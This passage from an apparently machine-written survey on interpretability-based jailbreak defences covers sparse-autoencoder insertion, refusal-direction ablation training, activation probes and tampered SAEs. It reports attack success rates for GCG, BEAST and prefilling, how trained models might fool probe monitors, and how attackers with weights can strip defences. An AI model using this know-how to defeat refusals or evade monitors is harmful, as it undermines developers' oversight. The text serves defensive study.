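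The Llama 8B row shows two problems. Without the SAE, this model answered 18.8% of the harmful requests when they had no suffix, so the SAE made it slightly more willing to comply. The suffix made against the SAE also did worse than no suffix, so the search had failed to find a good attack, though a stronger one might. Saiyed and colleagues did run GCG for three times as long on 50 requests, but they report figures only for suffixes moved between the defended and undefended versions of a model. The longer search raised the success rate of suffixes made against the defended Llama and tried on the ordinary one from 24% to 64%, so it clearly found better attacks of some kind.

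They also tried BEAST, which builds suffixes without using gradients. Its median success rate fell from 19.4% on ordinary models to 9.7% on models with an SAE. This is weak evidence about the defence, because the ordinary models answered fewer requests with a BEAST suffix (20.4% on average) than with no suffix (30.9%). On ready-made jailbreak prompts, the SAE's measured benefit depended on the judge. Average success fell from 23% to 16% according to HarmBench's classifier, but only from 45% to 41% according to WildGuard.

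The study's largest gap is that it includes no standard test of knowledge or reasoning, so it doesn't show how much the SAEs harm the model's abilities. On Gemma 2 9B, 0.9% of attack suffixes made without an SAE succeeded when an SAE with about 11 active features per token was added, compared with 21.2% for an SAE with 310. Saiyed and colleagues take this as evidence that sparse codes disrupt attacks. But an SAE with only 11 active features also discards more of the information the model needs to answer anything well, and an impaired model seldom produces an answer that a judge would count as harmful. MMLU scores for the same settings would help decide between these explanations.

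### Training with the refusal direction removed

Developers can also use interpretability during training. Ordinary adversarial training is expensive for a chat model, because it needs new attack prompts whenever the model changes and each GCG suffix takes hundreds of steps to find. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaced the search with a subtraction. They argued that jailbreaks share one mechanism, which is to remove the refusal direction from the activations, so that ablating the direction during training can stand in for all of them. In outline, such training minimises

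$$-\log p_{\text{ablated}}(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful request}) \;-\; \log p(\text{helpful answer} \mid \text{harmless request}).$$

The model has to learn to refuse without the direction it normally uses. Yu and colleagues report that this training made three popular models considerably more robust to a wide range of attacks and used much less computation than earlier methods.

Their claim about a universal mechanism now looks too strong. It fits the suffix that Arditi and colleagues examined, but not the jailbreaks in which Kumar and Ahuja found that several features were involved. The training could still be useful if many but not all jailbreaks weaken that direction.

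Several later defences build on this idea. DeepRefusal, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), ablates the direction at random during fine-tuning, so that the model has to rebuild its refusal when the direction is missing. It also trains the model on examples in which a harmful answer has already begun and the model has to break off and refuse, which prepares it for prefilling. The ablation-resistant tuning of Kuo and colleagues and the false answers in *Fool's Gold* also depend on simulated ablation. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) puts the most recent of these defences, ABS-Align, through a wider set of tests, including ablation, two attacks that prune neurons important to safety, and attackers who adapt to the defence.

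### Classifiers that read activations

Reading activations does less damage than editing them, because the model's computation stays as it was. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. A linear probe estimates the probability that a conversation is harmful as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the bias $b$. With $\mathbf{w}$ = (2, −1) and $b$ = −3, the activation (4, 2) gives a probability of 0.95 and the activation (1, 1) gives 0.12. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs billions to compute the activation in the first place. A developer who already runs the model gets the probe's reading almost free, whereas a separate language model that screens the text adds its own running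 cost.

A probe might also detect things that are hard to see in the text. If a jailbroken model still represents a request as harmful, as Zhao and colleagues found, a probe could detect this after the model has failed to refuse. The developer can then block the answer, pass the conversation to a slower and more careful filter, or turn on steering for that conversation alone. How much a probe adds to a text classifier depends on the task. In *Fool's Gold*, it added little when the task was to tell flawed answers from sound ones.

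Developers can go further and train the model until the probes no longer detect harm. But the model may learn to produce activations that the probe classifies as harmless while its behaviour stays harmful, which would also make the probe useless as a monitor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this. One version trains against a linear probe. Another uses a polytope, a region of activation space with many flat sides, and the researchers keep updating the polytope as the model changes.

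Models trained with the updated polytope gave few harmful answers under GCG and prefilling attacks. The researchers also applied the polytope training to a Llama 3 8B model whose refusals had been removed by ablation, and it resisted both attacks better than the original Llama. Running Heretic, the automatic ablation tool, on the trained models had little effect on how harmful their answers were.

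The researchers call these results a proof of concept because none of the attacks took the probes into account. They cite Bailey and colleagues (2026), who found that attacks optimised against such defences can get around them. The SAE experiments on the Gemma models are a good reason to take that warning seriously.

### Unreliable readings and tampered tools

Defences that depend on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also inherit their weaknesses. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that small edits to an input can change the features an SAE reports, and concluded that SAEs may be unsuitable for monitoring without further safeguards. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can tamper with a published SAE before others download it.

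These findings matter for the defences above because Assogba et al. and Saiyed et al. both used SAEs published by others. That is reasonable in research, but a company that put a downloaded SAE into a product would have to trust the SAE's publisher as much as the model's, and should test the model's behaviour with the SAE in place.

### Who can switch the defence off

Steering vectors, inserted SAEs and probes protect a model only while they are in use. A developer who hosts the model can apply them for every customer, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Storing a steering vector in the published weights as a bias would not help much, since the new owner could subtract it or fine-tune the model.

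Defences that work through training remain in the weights when a developer publishes a model. Anyone who has the weights can then attack these defences by any method, including the ablation and long fine-tuning runs that have broken most protected models so far. Such defences therefore protect a published model much less than one kept on a server.

The asymmetry also affects how to interpret the tests. An attacker who can compute gradients through an inserted SAE usually has the weights, and would delete the SAE instead of attacking it. Attackers who cannot delete it usually have no gradients either, and must rely on methods like PAIR. The white-box results are most relevant to a company that hosts a published model with a published SAE inside it, because an attacker could run the same model and SAE locally, search for a suffix that defeats them, and send it to the company's service.
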